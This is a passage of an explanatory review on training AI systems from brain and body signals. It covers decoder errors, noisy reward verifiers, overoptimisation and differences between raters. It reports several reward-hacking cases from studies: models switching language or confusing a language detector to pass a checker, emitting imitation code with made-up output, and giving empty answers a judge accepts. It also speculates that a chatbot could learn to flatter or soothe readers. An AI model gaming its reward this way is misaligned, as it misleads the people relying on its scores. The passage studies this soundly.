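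Ten people each looked at 130 images next to the requests that had produced them. They pressed a button to rate each image satisfactory or unsatisfactory, then immediately rated it again. The researchers discarded images with inconsistent ratings, which removed many of the doubtful cases that a brain signal might have helped with. They trained the decoder on the remaining ratings.

The best decoder distinguished satisfaction from dissatisfaction 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. It had already learned general features of EEG from a large collection of other recordings. The researchers kept hand movement out of the data by using the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press. Accuracy dropped most, to 75.9%, when they left out the electrodes at the front of the head, and least when they left out those over the brain's movement areas. This supports their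 view that the decoder wasn't simply detecting preparation for a button press.

Zhang and colleagues don't establish how much information the EEG added to the images. Unsatisfactory images might share visible features, such as garbled lettering or the wrong number of objects, that evoke distinctive responses in the visual system. A model given only the image and the request could test this, as the text-only decoder did for film reviews, but they report no such comparison for predicting a person's satisfaction.

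In the live loop, a person looked at an image while the decoder estimated their satisfaction. If the estimate was above 50%, the system kept the image. If it was lower, a second AI model examined the image and the original request, rewrote the instructions and had the generator try again, up to five times. Both models stayed frozen, so nothing learned from a person's response to one image carried over to the next. Donoso cites the study as a successful use of EEG to align a model's outputs with human preferences. That is fair for the outputs, but the study isn't evidence that training on EEG works.

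The results look impressive. People's own ratings, given separately from the decoder's estimates, determined the final success rate.

| Image generator | Satisfactory first images | Satisfactory after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% |

Zhang and colleagues compare only the first image with the image at the end of the loop. They don't report what happens when the second AI model rewrites the instructions five times without any EEG. That model never receives the EEG signal, which determines only whether it makes another revision. It bases each revision on the request, the current instructions and the image.

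Repeated attempts can produce a large improvement on their own. Suppose each image from Qwen-image-plus had an independent 39% chance of being satisfactory, and someone stopped at the first good one. The chance of success within six images would be 1 − 0.61^6, or about 95%. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent: a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. Still, a rise from 39% to 80% could occur even if the brain signal carried no information about what is wrong with an image.

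A competent model that keeps correcting its own work would be expected to improve steadily, so the steady improvement over five rounds that Zhang and colleagues cite does not by itself show that EEG guides the process. Testing whether it does would require at least a version that always used all five rounds and one that stopped based on the AI model's own score, as many similar systems do. Replacing EEG with an ordinary button would show how much accuracy the user loses by relying on EEG.

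For people who can't press a button, the decoder could be worth using despite some loss of accuracy. It would first need another way to find the right two seconds, because the button press marked them in the training data.

### Why these experiments could not reveal much gaming

None of the experiments tested whether a system had learned to raise its signal without performing better. Several included independent measures, such as completed tasks or separate human ratings, which could have exposed a severe failure, but the researchers used them only to measure performance.

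The table shows who reacted to what in each experiment, and which comparisons the researchers ran.

| Study | Whose reactions supplied the feedback | Labels behind the decoder | Comparison without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | People who watched maze runs made before training | Right and wrong moves | Game reward alone |
| Kim and colleagues, both studies | People who had watched a different robot | Whether that robot made an error | Task reward alone, but no shuffled recordings |
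| Harada and Oseki | People who had read existing reviews | Sentiment of the sentences | Text alone, and text with noise |
| Zhuang and colleagues | No one during training; a network predicted the response | Size of the drivers' brain responses | Ordinary rewards and RLHF, but no hazard detector |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who watched the system live | Satisfied or unsatisfied | First image only, with no refinement without EEG |

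A system can learn to provoke a person's reactions only if its outputs affect someone's signals and training then makes the outputs that produce better signals more common. In Zhang's study, people reacted live, but no model learned from their reactions. The game program, robot arms, simulated car and language model learned, but from reactions people had already had to something else, or from a network's predictions.

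Those learners could have exploited errors in a decoder or predictor, but they had no opportunity to discover what flatters, soothes or distracts a human watcher. A chatbot trained for months on its readers' reactions would have that opportunity with every answer. The fNIRS work in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* doesn't test this situation either, since it concerns the decoding step.

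## How decoding errors affect learning

A decoder that misjudges one event in five, which is fairly typical for error-related potentials, is unreliable on individual answers. It may still work well for training, because training averages over many events. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. But if the decoder flags some actions too often or too rarely for reasons unrelated to their quality, the system can learn the wrong behaviour, and recording more people for longer won't correct it.

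### Errors that ignore the action

Suppose a decoder has sensitivity T and false positive rate F, and both are the same for every action. If a perfect judge would call an action wrong a share e of the time, the decoder flags T of those occasions and F of the others:

flag rate = T × e + F × (1 − e) = F + (T − F) × e

As long as T is greater than F, an action that is wrong more often gets more flags on average. With T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, an action that is wrong 30% of the time gets flagged 38% of the time, and one that is wrong 20% of the time gets flagged 32% of the time. The better action still gets fewer flags, but the difference between the two shrinks from ten percentage points to six.

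A smaller lead takes more data to detect. A developer would need about 150 perfect verdicts on each action, or about 500 decoded ones, for the lead to reach twice its standard error. As a rule of thumb, decoding errors multiply the data needed by 1/(T − F)², which is 2.8 in this example. The actual factor is 3.4, because flag rates closer to 50% also vary more. With T = 0.6 and F = 0.4, the rule gives a factor of 25.

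When errors are rare, individual flags become unreliable, as they do when a polygraph screens a mostly loyal workforce. If 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same decoder flags 16 of them along with 196 correct ones, so only about one flag in 13 marks a real error. The average flag rate over many answers is still informative. The decoder would flag 21.8% of answers from a model that errs 3% of the time, and 20.6% from one that errs 1% of the time. But it would take about 9,300 decoded answers from each model to show that difference as clearly as 390 perfect verdicts would. That is about 24 times as many, far more than the rule of thumb suggests, because false alarms add a lot of random variation that perfect verdicts on rare errors don't have. A model could therefore learn from the decoder's verdicts in principle even when errors are rare, but it may learn too slowly for the decoder to be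 worth using.

Most experiments on faulty rewards use automatic verifiers instead of decoders. A verifier checks an answer against an answer key, or runs tests on a program, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Like a decoder, it can miss an error by accepting a wrong answer or raise a false alarm by rejecting a right one, so the same formula applies.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used it to model how a policy changes during training. If b is the share of bad answers, η the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards, then

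rate of change of b = −η × ((T − F) / σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

Everything on the right side of the equation except T − F is positive, so bad answers die out when T − F is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At exactly zero, the policy drifts. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the test results for a small language model that was learning to write Python. As predicted, its accuracy rose when T − F was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that as long as T − F stays above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not how well it ends up performing.

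That conclusion holds only partly in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although T − F was 0.4. A model that learns more slowly may also have a lower score when training ends. In the work by Rad and colleagues, a model trained with T − F at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's mistakes were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. It scored 20.8 when trained without verifier mistakes. For a decoder, this suggests that missed errors may do somewhat more harm than false alarms, even at the same T − F.

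*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic. It found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with measurable losses at 20 to 30% and no safe threshold. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that its wrong labels came from a model's own wrong answers. The noise was not random, because each wrong label rewarded a particular mistake the model was already inclined to make.

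Language models sometimes improve even when T equals F, which means the reward carries no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the other 2.9. An improvement after training on brain signals therefore doesn't prove that the signals were informative. The comparison with shuffled recordings, which the robot arm studies lacked, would help to show whether they were.

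### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know T and F can remove the average distortion from the reward. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, derived a general method, which for a decoder's flags reduces to

corrected error score = (flag − F) / (T − F)

where flag is 1 if the decoder raised one and 0 if it didn't. With T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, a flag counts as 1.33 errors and the absence of a flag as −0.33. No single action can contain −0.33 errors, but the averages come out right. A real error scores 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a correct action scores 0.

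The correction rescales every score in the same way, so it doesn't change which of two actions looks better. It makes a difference when the size of the reward matters, such as when the program also earns points from the task or when some attempts last longer than others. Wang and colleagues tested it on CartPole, a game in which a program earns a point for every moment it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200. They randomly turned some of those points into penalties. Once more than half are flipped, the program loses points on average by keeping the pole up, so it does best to drop it immediately. At a high noise level, one standard learning program averaged 17 points without the correction and 186 with it.

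The correction can't restore the information the decoder lost. It makes individual rewards more variable, and Wang and colleagues' upper limit on the data needed again grows as 1/(T − F)². They suggest blending raw and corrected rewards, which adds a little bias but makes learning steadier.

Researchers also have to estimate T and F. Wang and colleagues did this by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation, treating the majority as the truth and counting how often single rewards disagreed. In CartPole, this worked about as well as knowing the rates, and the program averaged 189. With brain signals, the method would fail for any error that the decoder usually misses, because the majority would be wrong. Calibration trials with known errors give a more direct estimate if the rates stay the same afterwards.

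Decoders usually produce a probability instead of a yes or no, and mistakes vary in severity. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the error model to such continuous rewards by dividing them into intervals and assigning each interval a probability that noise moves a reward from it into another. The extension also covers noise that changes which policy is best. For example, if a decoder flags serious mistakes 80% of the time, correct actions 20% and minor mistakes 15%, a policy that constantly makes minor mistakes would look better than one that makes none.

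Xu and colleagues took a different approach because they feared that wrong labels from the decoder would destabilise training. In the version of their maze experiment in which people watched runs beforehand, they first looked for the set of move values that best explained all the labels together, instead of giving the program each label directly as a reward. They assumed that people approve of moves a good player would usually make. With this method, a single wrong label has little influence. But if the decoder misses the same kind of bad move every time, that move will get a high value.

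### When the flags depend on the action

Suppose action A is always wrong but the decoder flags it as an error only 15% of the time, while action B is always right but is flagged 20% of the time. A system trained to avoid flags will learn to choose A. With 100 recordings of each action, A will have the lower flag rate about four times in five, rising to more than 99% of the time with 1,000 recordings of each. More data reduces random variation but not the decoder's five-point bias toward A, so it makes the system more likely to learn the wrong action.

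The correction doesn't help either. With the usual rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives error rates of zero for B and −8% for A. A negative rate is impossible, so developers could treat one as a sign that the decoder's error rates don't apply to that action. But if A's flag rate were 25%, the correction would give a plausible 8%, and developers would have no such sign.

A decoder with good average sensitivity can still have this problem. Suppose nine out of ten errors in the calibration session are obvious ones, which the decoder catches 87% of the time, and the tenth is like action A. The decoder's overall sensitivity is 80%. During training, the policy abandons the obvious errors first, so a growing share of the remaining errors are the kind the decoder misses. Its sensitivity then falls towards 15%, below its false positive rate, and T − F turns negative. Sensitivity therefore depends partly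 on which mistakes the policy currently makes. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

Several features of brain recordings could make flags depend on the action:

- **Visual flashes.** In the maze that Xu and colleagues used, the program's marker blinked whenever it hit a wall. The blink accompanied only one kind of bad move, and the brain's response to it could have given the decoder an easy clue. A pointless step back along an open corridor caused no blink.
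- **Eye movements.** A robot that reaches across a table draws the wearer's eyes further than one that moves a short way. If traces of those eye movements remain in the recording and resemble an error response, the decoder will penalise long reaches even when they are correct.
- **Novelty.** Rare events produce a larger P300, as Poole and Lee note, so a correct but unusual action may get extra flags. The system would then try it less often, which would keep it unusual.
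- **Quiet errors.** Omissions and false claims that the reader can't recognise may get no more flags than correct statements.

No study of brain signals has measured how much such biases change what a system learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did the equivalent experiment with verifiers. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, and built specific faults into the verifier. Randomly flipping rewards only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the models switched to another format. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the program that identified the language.

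Accepting wrong answers did more damage. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a clean checker. When the accepted word was "python", the model started writing imitation code followed by made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

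Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. For every answer containing the word, they calculate how much better or worse it truly is than the model's other answers to the same question, then average the results. A frequent pattern with a negative average tends to cause collapse, while one with a positive average tends to cause a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative average usually fade before the model can learn to exploit them. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one produced a plateau. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

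A brain decoder is a learned program, so its faults may be more like those of a language model used as a judge than those of a simple checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten training runs against such a judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. A reader's brain would probably also produce few error responses to an empty answer, at least after the first surprise.

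Faults in real verifiers are sometimes milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that wrongly passed some programs, and found that training did not increase the share of such programs. But close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in particular tasks, and the averages hid this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless or even useful, depending on the starting policy and the learning method. For example, underrating a mediocre answer might push a policy towards a better one. A developer would find it hard to rely on this without already knowing which answers are better.

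Occasional accurate feedback can limit the harm. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models generally kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct answers.

### What strong selection does to an imperfect score

So far the system has compared only a few actions. A language model can produce almost unlimited answers, and training searches among them for high scores. As it searches more answers, decoding error accounts for more of the top answer's score.

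Let each answer's score be its true value plus an error. If both follow independent bell curves with an average of zero, the expected value of an answer with a given score is

expected value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

where var stands for variance, the square of the typical spread. If the error has three times the variance of the value, an answer that scores 5 has an expected value of 1.25. The score exaggerates how good the answer is, but choosing a higher score always brings a higher expected value.

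This reassuring result depends on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose instead that a neural predictor scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and greatly overrates the other one, regardless of its quality. The amount of overrating varies so much that the most overrated answer always scores highest. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scoring answer, in units of the typical spread between answers.

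| Answers to choose from | Perfect score | Bell-curve error | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With ten answers, the predictor with rare errors is almost perfect and much better than the one with bell-curve errors, but with 10,000 it is worthless, because at least one answer is almost certain to be overrated. An ordinary accuracy test on a few hundred answers might well favour the wrong predictor.

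Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while being no better than the model it started from. RLHF's penalty for drifting from that model doesn't rule this out. Suppose the original model gives answers with a reward of a million once in a trillion times, and the new policy gives them once in 10,000 times. This adds 100 points to the average reward, but the average drift (the KL divergence) is less than 0.002, so the penalty is tiny. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but they don't expect every training run to find one.

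When a decoder outputs a probability as the reward, the reward stays between 0 and 1, so it can't have heavy tails. A reward based on raw voltage, or on a predictor with no upper limit, lacks this protection.

Bounded or light-tailed errors can still cause trouble if their size depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. The score is exact except for answers within 1 point of the average, where it contains a random error with a spread of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the score is unbiased. Yet a score of 5 is thousands of times more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. Raising the required score never reliably finds an excellent answer, because the expected value of the chosen answer stays at about 1 or below. A decoder that decodes clear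 cases well and ambiguous ones badly might have a similar weakness, although its bounded output would limit how high the required score could be set.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the best of n answers, its gain followed

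true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

Bell-curve errors that are independent of an answer's true value can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, found little sign of heavy tails, and likewise suspect that the errors depend on the answers' true value.

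Selecting among a model's answers can cause the same decline without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that picking the highest-scoring of n answers eventually makes results worse as n grows. The image generator that used EEG to decide when to stop made at most six images per request, so it applied very little selection pressure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall in results, and finds that more pessimistic scoring lets them keep improving as n grows.

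How far a developer can safely push also depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Allowing more drift than about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

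The tolerance of random noise is encouraging for physiological signals. But the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 to a million would raise it by only about 40%. Each comparison would require someone to read two answers while wearing sensors. The result also doesn't cover a decoder that makes the same mistake about the same kind of answer every time.

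## How signals differ between people and over time

The error rates T and F depend on the wearer as well as on the action. Rates measured on one group of people may not hold for the next person, or for the same person a week later. If a reward combines many people's signals, people whose reactions are easy to decode will influence it more than people whose reactions are faint.

### Why a decoder fails on a new person

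The cortex folds differently in every person, and the direction a patch of cortex faces affects where its voltage appears on the scalp. The same brain activity can therefore produce a strong signal at one person's electrode and a weak one at another's. Skulls also vary in thickness, and an electrode cap rarely sits in exactly the same place twice. Bored wearers have smaller error responses, and older people's brain responses tend to come later. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and some antihistamines reduce sweating.

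Even a brain response that comes slightly late can mislead a decoder, just as a misjudged starting time can.

In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) measured how much decoding accuracy varies between people. They tested five decoders on each person in a dataset after training them on everyone else, using three electrodes and no calibration. EEGNet, a small neural network, had the best average accuracy index for error responses, at 0.86 for 11 people in a cursor task and 0.87 for 40 people who had made slips of their own. Its index for individuals ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 in the cursor task and from 0.58 to almost 1 for the slips.

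All five decoders scored about 0.6 on the person whose signals were hardest to decode in the cursor task, so the cause was probably that person's response or recording. For another person, EEGNet scored 0.80, but a decoder that compares each response with other people's average waveform scored only 0.61. An unusually shaped response would explain that gap.

Decoding of the N400, the brain's response to words that don't fit their context, transferred less well to new people. The best decoder averaged 0.59 with three electrodes and 0.76 with 30. Of these tests, the N400 test is the most similar to reading a chatbot's answer.

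These results support calibration-free decoding for many people in simple tasks, but they don't show that it will work for every rater. A company that claims it will should publish scores for individual people who were not in its decoder's training data. A decoder can score well on average for the people it was trained on and fail completely on new people, as happened in a study with fNIRS.

### Transfer between people in an fNIRS study

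*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the work in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026. The researchers recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and analysed data from 23. Each participant wore a headband that shone infrared light into the front of the brain.

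The three tasks were to place a cube at a marked goal with a robot arm, land a spacecraft between flags (Lunar Lander), and fly a bird through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). People watched a program perform the task in the passive version and performed it themselves in the active version. Each person completed three or four of the six combinations of task and version, each lasting two to five minutes.

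In the passive version, the program began well and at some point switched to bad actions. The researchers labelled everything after the switch as suboptimal, such as the robot moving smoothly to the wrong place, or worst-case, such as the robot jerking about or dropping the cube. The decoder received summary statistics from five to seven seconds of recording at a time, to allow for the lag in blood flow.

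The researchers report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of the decoder's flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The table shows scores for people whose other data was in the training set ("known"), for new people, and for new people after calibration with about 20% of their own data. Guessing would score 0.50 with two levels of performance and 0.33 with three.

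| Task | Two levels: known | New | Calibrated | Three levels: known | New | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
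| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

With two levels, the reported average fell from 0.67 for known people to about 0.49 for new people. With three levels, it fell from 0.46 to about 0.29. The results for new people were no better than guessing.

Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised the average F1 score by a relative 17% with two levels and 41% with three, although the figures in the table imply a two-level gain closer to 13%. The averages rose to about 0.55 and 0.41, only slightly above chance. If a score of 0.55 means that the decoder catches 55% of errors and wrongly flags 45% of correct actions, the difference between those rates (T − F) is 0.1, and learning from its flags would take roughly 100 times as much data as learning from perfect verdicts.

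Decoders trained on a single person did much better on that person, at 0.79 with two levels and 0.75 with three, but none of them worked on anyone else. The high scores may be inflated, because consecutive stretches of recording overlapped by several seconds. If overlapping stretches were split between the training and test data, the decoders were tested partly on data used to train them.

Neither watching nor controlling consistently made the signals easier to decode. Participants described watching the two games as "boring", which may have weakened their reactions. When they had control, the labels described their own play, so the decoder may have detected effort or frustration instead of a judgment about a machine.

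In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot. The robot learned from the same actions that these people had watched or controlled, but the lag in blood flow makes it hard to match a reaction to a single action. Learning improved when the researchers added the decoded signal to the robot's estimates of each action's value, and the benefit shrank when they added noise to the decoder. Adding the signal to the reward itself made little or no difference. They trained the decoders on all the participants together, so the result doesn't cover feedback from a new person. They also note that their labels follow a near-optimal policy and may not match what the participant thought.

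### Pretraining on many people

A comparison with a decoder trained only on the new person's 20% would have shown how much the other people's data contributed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for EEG in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. They tested 30 models pretrained on large collections of recordings to learn general features, and 25 conventional decoders, on 57 tasks. The pretrained models did better on most tasks.

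But pretraining helped least when labelled data was scarce. Compared with training the same network from scratch, it improved the average score by 0.4% with 2% of a task's labelled examples and by 8.2% with all of them. The labels came from whole groups, not one new person, so this doesn't quite test personal calibration. It does suggest that pretraining is better at helping a decoder learn from plentiful labels than at reducing the number of labels it needs.

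More recordings still help. When Chen and colleagues increased one model's pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours, its average score rose by 4.2 percentage points on new people and 6.7 points on people in the task's training data. Pretraining on more people may therefore improve decoding for everyone without closing the gap between known and new wearers. Some calibration for new wearers remains worthwhile. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes work in which retraining a decoder on a small fraction of a new person's data clearly beat using it unchanged.

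### People whose skin barely responds

Calibration can't recover a reaction that the sensor doesn't pick up. Some people's skin conductance hardly changes, and psychologists often exclude these "non-responders" from their analyses. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* (Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 publications on fear conditioning, in which people learn that one signal predicts something unpleasant and another doesn't. Sixteen of the publications had a rule for non-responders and excluded between 0% and 14% of participants. The smallest change that counted as a response ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 microsiemens, so the same person could be a responder in one laboratory and not in another.

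Individual studies can lose more people. *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans* excluded 2 of 30 volunteers as non-responders, while *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals* excluded 9 of 47. In *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress*, the signal was too weak relative to the noise in 63 of 301 people. The last two studies each lost about a fifth of their participants, but they used electrodes made for MRI scanners, where recording is harder, so a rating room might lose fewer.

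People can learn to tell a threatening signal from a safe one without showing it in their skin response. Lonsdorf and colleagues reanalysed data from 32 people whose skin responded no more strongly to the threatening signal than to the safe one. When asked to rate their fear, these people still distinguished the two signals very clearly, with an effect size of 1.71. A reward based on skin conductance would have missed this difference.

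### Drift, fatigue and habituation

Electrodes dry out, caps shift and people sleep badly, so yesterday's calibration may not suit today's recording. *Enabling Rapid Calibration of BCI Systems that Detect Movement-Related Cortical Potentials* (2026) cites earlier results for a decoder that detected the intention to move in people with cerebral palsy. The decoder was about 75% accurate with same-day calibration, 60% when engineers reused it in another session and between 40% and 53% when they used it on other people. Movement signals in this group may be less stable than error responses in healthy adults, so the drop is only a rough guide for error responses.

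Even if a person's ErrP keeps its shape for months, a shifted electrode cap can ruin the decoder's accuracy. Wyman and Hirshfield combined the two sessions from each of six people in one dataset they used, so their average of 0.79 for that dataset doesn't show how much accuracy drops from one session to the next.

Reactions also fade with repetition, which is called habituation. In *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals*, skin responses shrank over two presentations before the learning phase and kept shrinking over ten presentations during it, even though one stimulus still predicted something unpleasant. A system rewarded for keeping its readers calm would therefore seem to improve during a session even if its output got no better.

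A reader's ErrPs would probably also weaken as they tire or come to expect mistakes. Unless engineers correct for this decline over time, a mistake in the 200th answer could receive a smaller penalty than an equally serious one in the first.

### Who the sensors measure badly

The quality of an fNIRS signal depends partly on hair and skin colour, because melanin in both absorbs some of the light. Yücel, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Hair and Skin Characteristics on Signal Quality*, studied 115 people and found that hair, skin pigmentation, head size, sex and age all affected the signal. *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data* found more unusable channels in people with darker skin and in those with black or red hair. *Developing Best Practices for Inclusion in fNIRS Research* explains that dense, coily hair can also keep the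 sensors from touching the scalp. A headband like the one Santaniello's group used avoids most of the hair, but its light still has to pass through skin.

Darker skin pigmentation can add noise, and according to *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation*, it probably also makes changes in blood oxygen look smaller than they are. A developer could mistake the smaller change for a weaker reaction and conclude that people with darker skin cared less about an answer.

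EEG electrodes need contact with the scalp. Louis, Webster and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hair me out* that methods with this requirement systematically exclude Black participants. Skin conductance can be measured without involving the hair, but it also differs between groups. In *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone*, a study of people who had experienced trauma, Black participants had lower baseline skin conductance than White participants, but the groups' responses during threat learning did not differ significantly. A reward based on absolute skin conductance could therefore score people with a lower baseline as calmer. Using changes from each person's baseline would avoid that error.

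Entry rules exclude still more people. Yücel and colleagues accepted only volunteers who had no psychiatric or neurological disorder and took no psychoactive medication. That makes sense for isolating the effects of hair and skin, but training data collected under similar rules couldn't show how a decoder performs on raters who take antidepressants.

Exclusion rules applied after recording can be just as selective. In a sample of 268 people, Lonsdorf and colleagues found that anxious people's skin responses tended to differ less between threat and safety. Excluding everyone with a small difference would therefore disproportionately remove anxious people, who might well judge an alarming answer differently from others.

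### What happens when developers combine the signals

Suppose v is how much a person approves of an answer and g is how strongly approval shows in that person's signal. Averaging the raw signals of n people gives

shared reward = (g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ) / n

If one person with a g of 4 slightly prefers answer A (v = 1 for A and 0 for B), and three people who each have a g of 1 prefer B by the same amount, A receives 4 points and B receives 3 before averaging, so A wins even though three of the four people prefer B.

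Using decoded error flags instead of raw signals doesn't solve this. In the cursor task, the easiest person to decode had an index of 0.98, and the hardest had 0.61. If their scores follow bell curves and each has their own best cutoff, T − F is about 0.87 for the first person and 0.15 for the second. When both notice a mistake, the first person's reaction raises the average flag rate almost six times as much as the second's.

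Developers could correct for this by dividing each person's flags by that person's T − F. But the corrected scores for the person whose signals are hardest to read would be very noisy, and making them equally precise would take roughly 30 times as many recordings. A developer with a limited budget would be tempted to drop that person.

For raw signals, the usual remedy is to normalise each person's data:

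normalised signal = (signal − person's average) / person's typical spread

Normalising helps when people differ only in how strongly their bodies react. Lonsdorf and colleagues give the example of two people who both respond four times as strongly to threat as to safety, although one person's responses are much smaller. A fixed cutoff could exclude the weaker responder, while normalising would treat the two alike.

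The same calculation goes wrong when the difference in spread reflects a real difference in how strongly people feel. If a nurse is alarmed by dangerous medical advice and a bored rater barely cares which answer wins, normalising makes the rater's slight preferences count as much as the nurse's alarm. Subtracting each person's average also hides whether someone disliked every answer.

Ordinary RLHF has a similar limitation, since each choice between two answers usually counts once, however strongly the rater feels. But one reason to record physiological signals is to capture that strength of feeling. Raw signals mix how strongly a person feels with how strongly that person's body tends to respond. Normalising the signals for each person adjusts for this difference, but developers can then no longer compare strength of feeling between people.

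### When the same reaction means opposite things

Normalising also assumes that a reaction means the same thing in everyone. Skin conductance and pupil size mainly reflect arousal, while heart rate and facial muscle activity better indicate whether a feeling is pleasant, according to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. A joke in a chatbot's answer could therefore raise skin conductance as much in an offended reader as in a delighted one.

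Combining several signals might separate the two if each emotion had its own bodily pattern. In *Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations*, Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies and found no one-to-one mapping between emotions and patterns of bodily response. They favour the theory that an emotion such as fear covers many different instances, whose bodily patterns depend on the situation. Researchers had long disagreed about this, and Kreibig (2010) described their positions as widely divergent in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*.

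In Neuroscience News' *Physiological Reactions to Emotions are Not Uniform*, a researcher named Harrison called the study impressive and said the whole idea of emotion-specific patterns needed rethinking. Others defend a weaker claim, that an emotion has a typical pattern even though individual instances vary. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this the prototype view.

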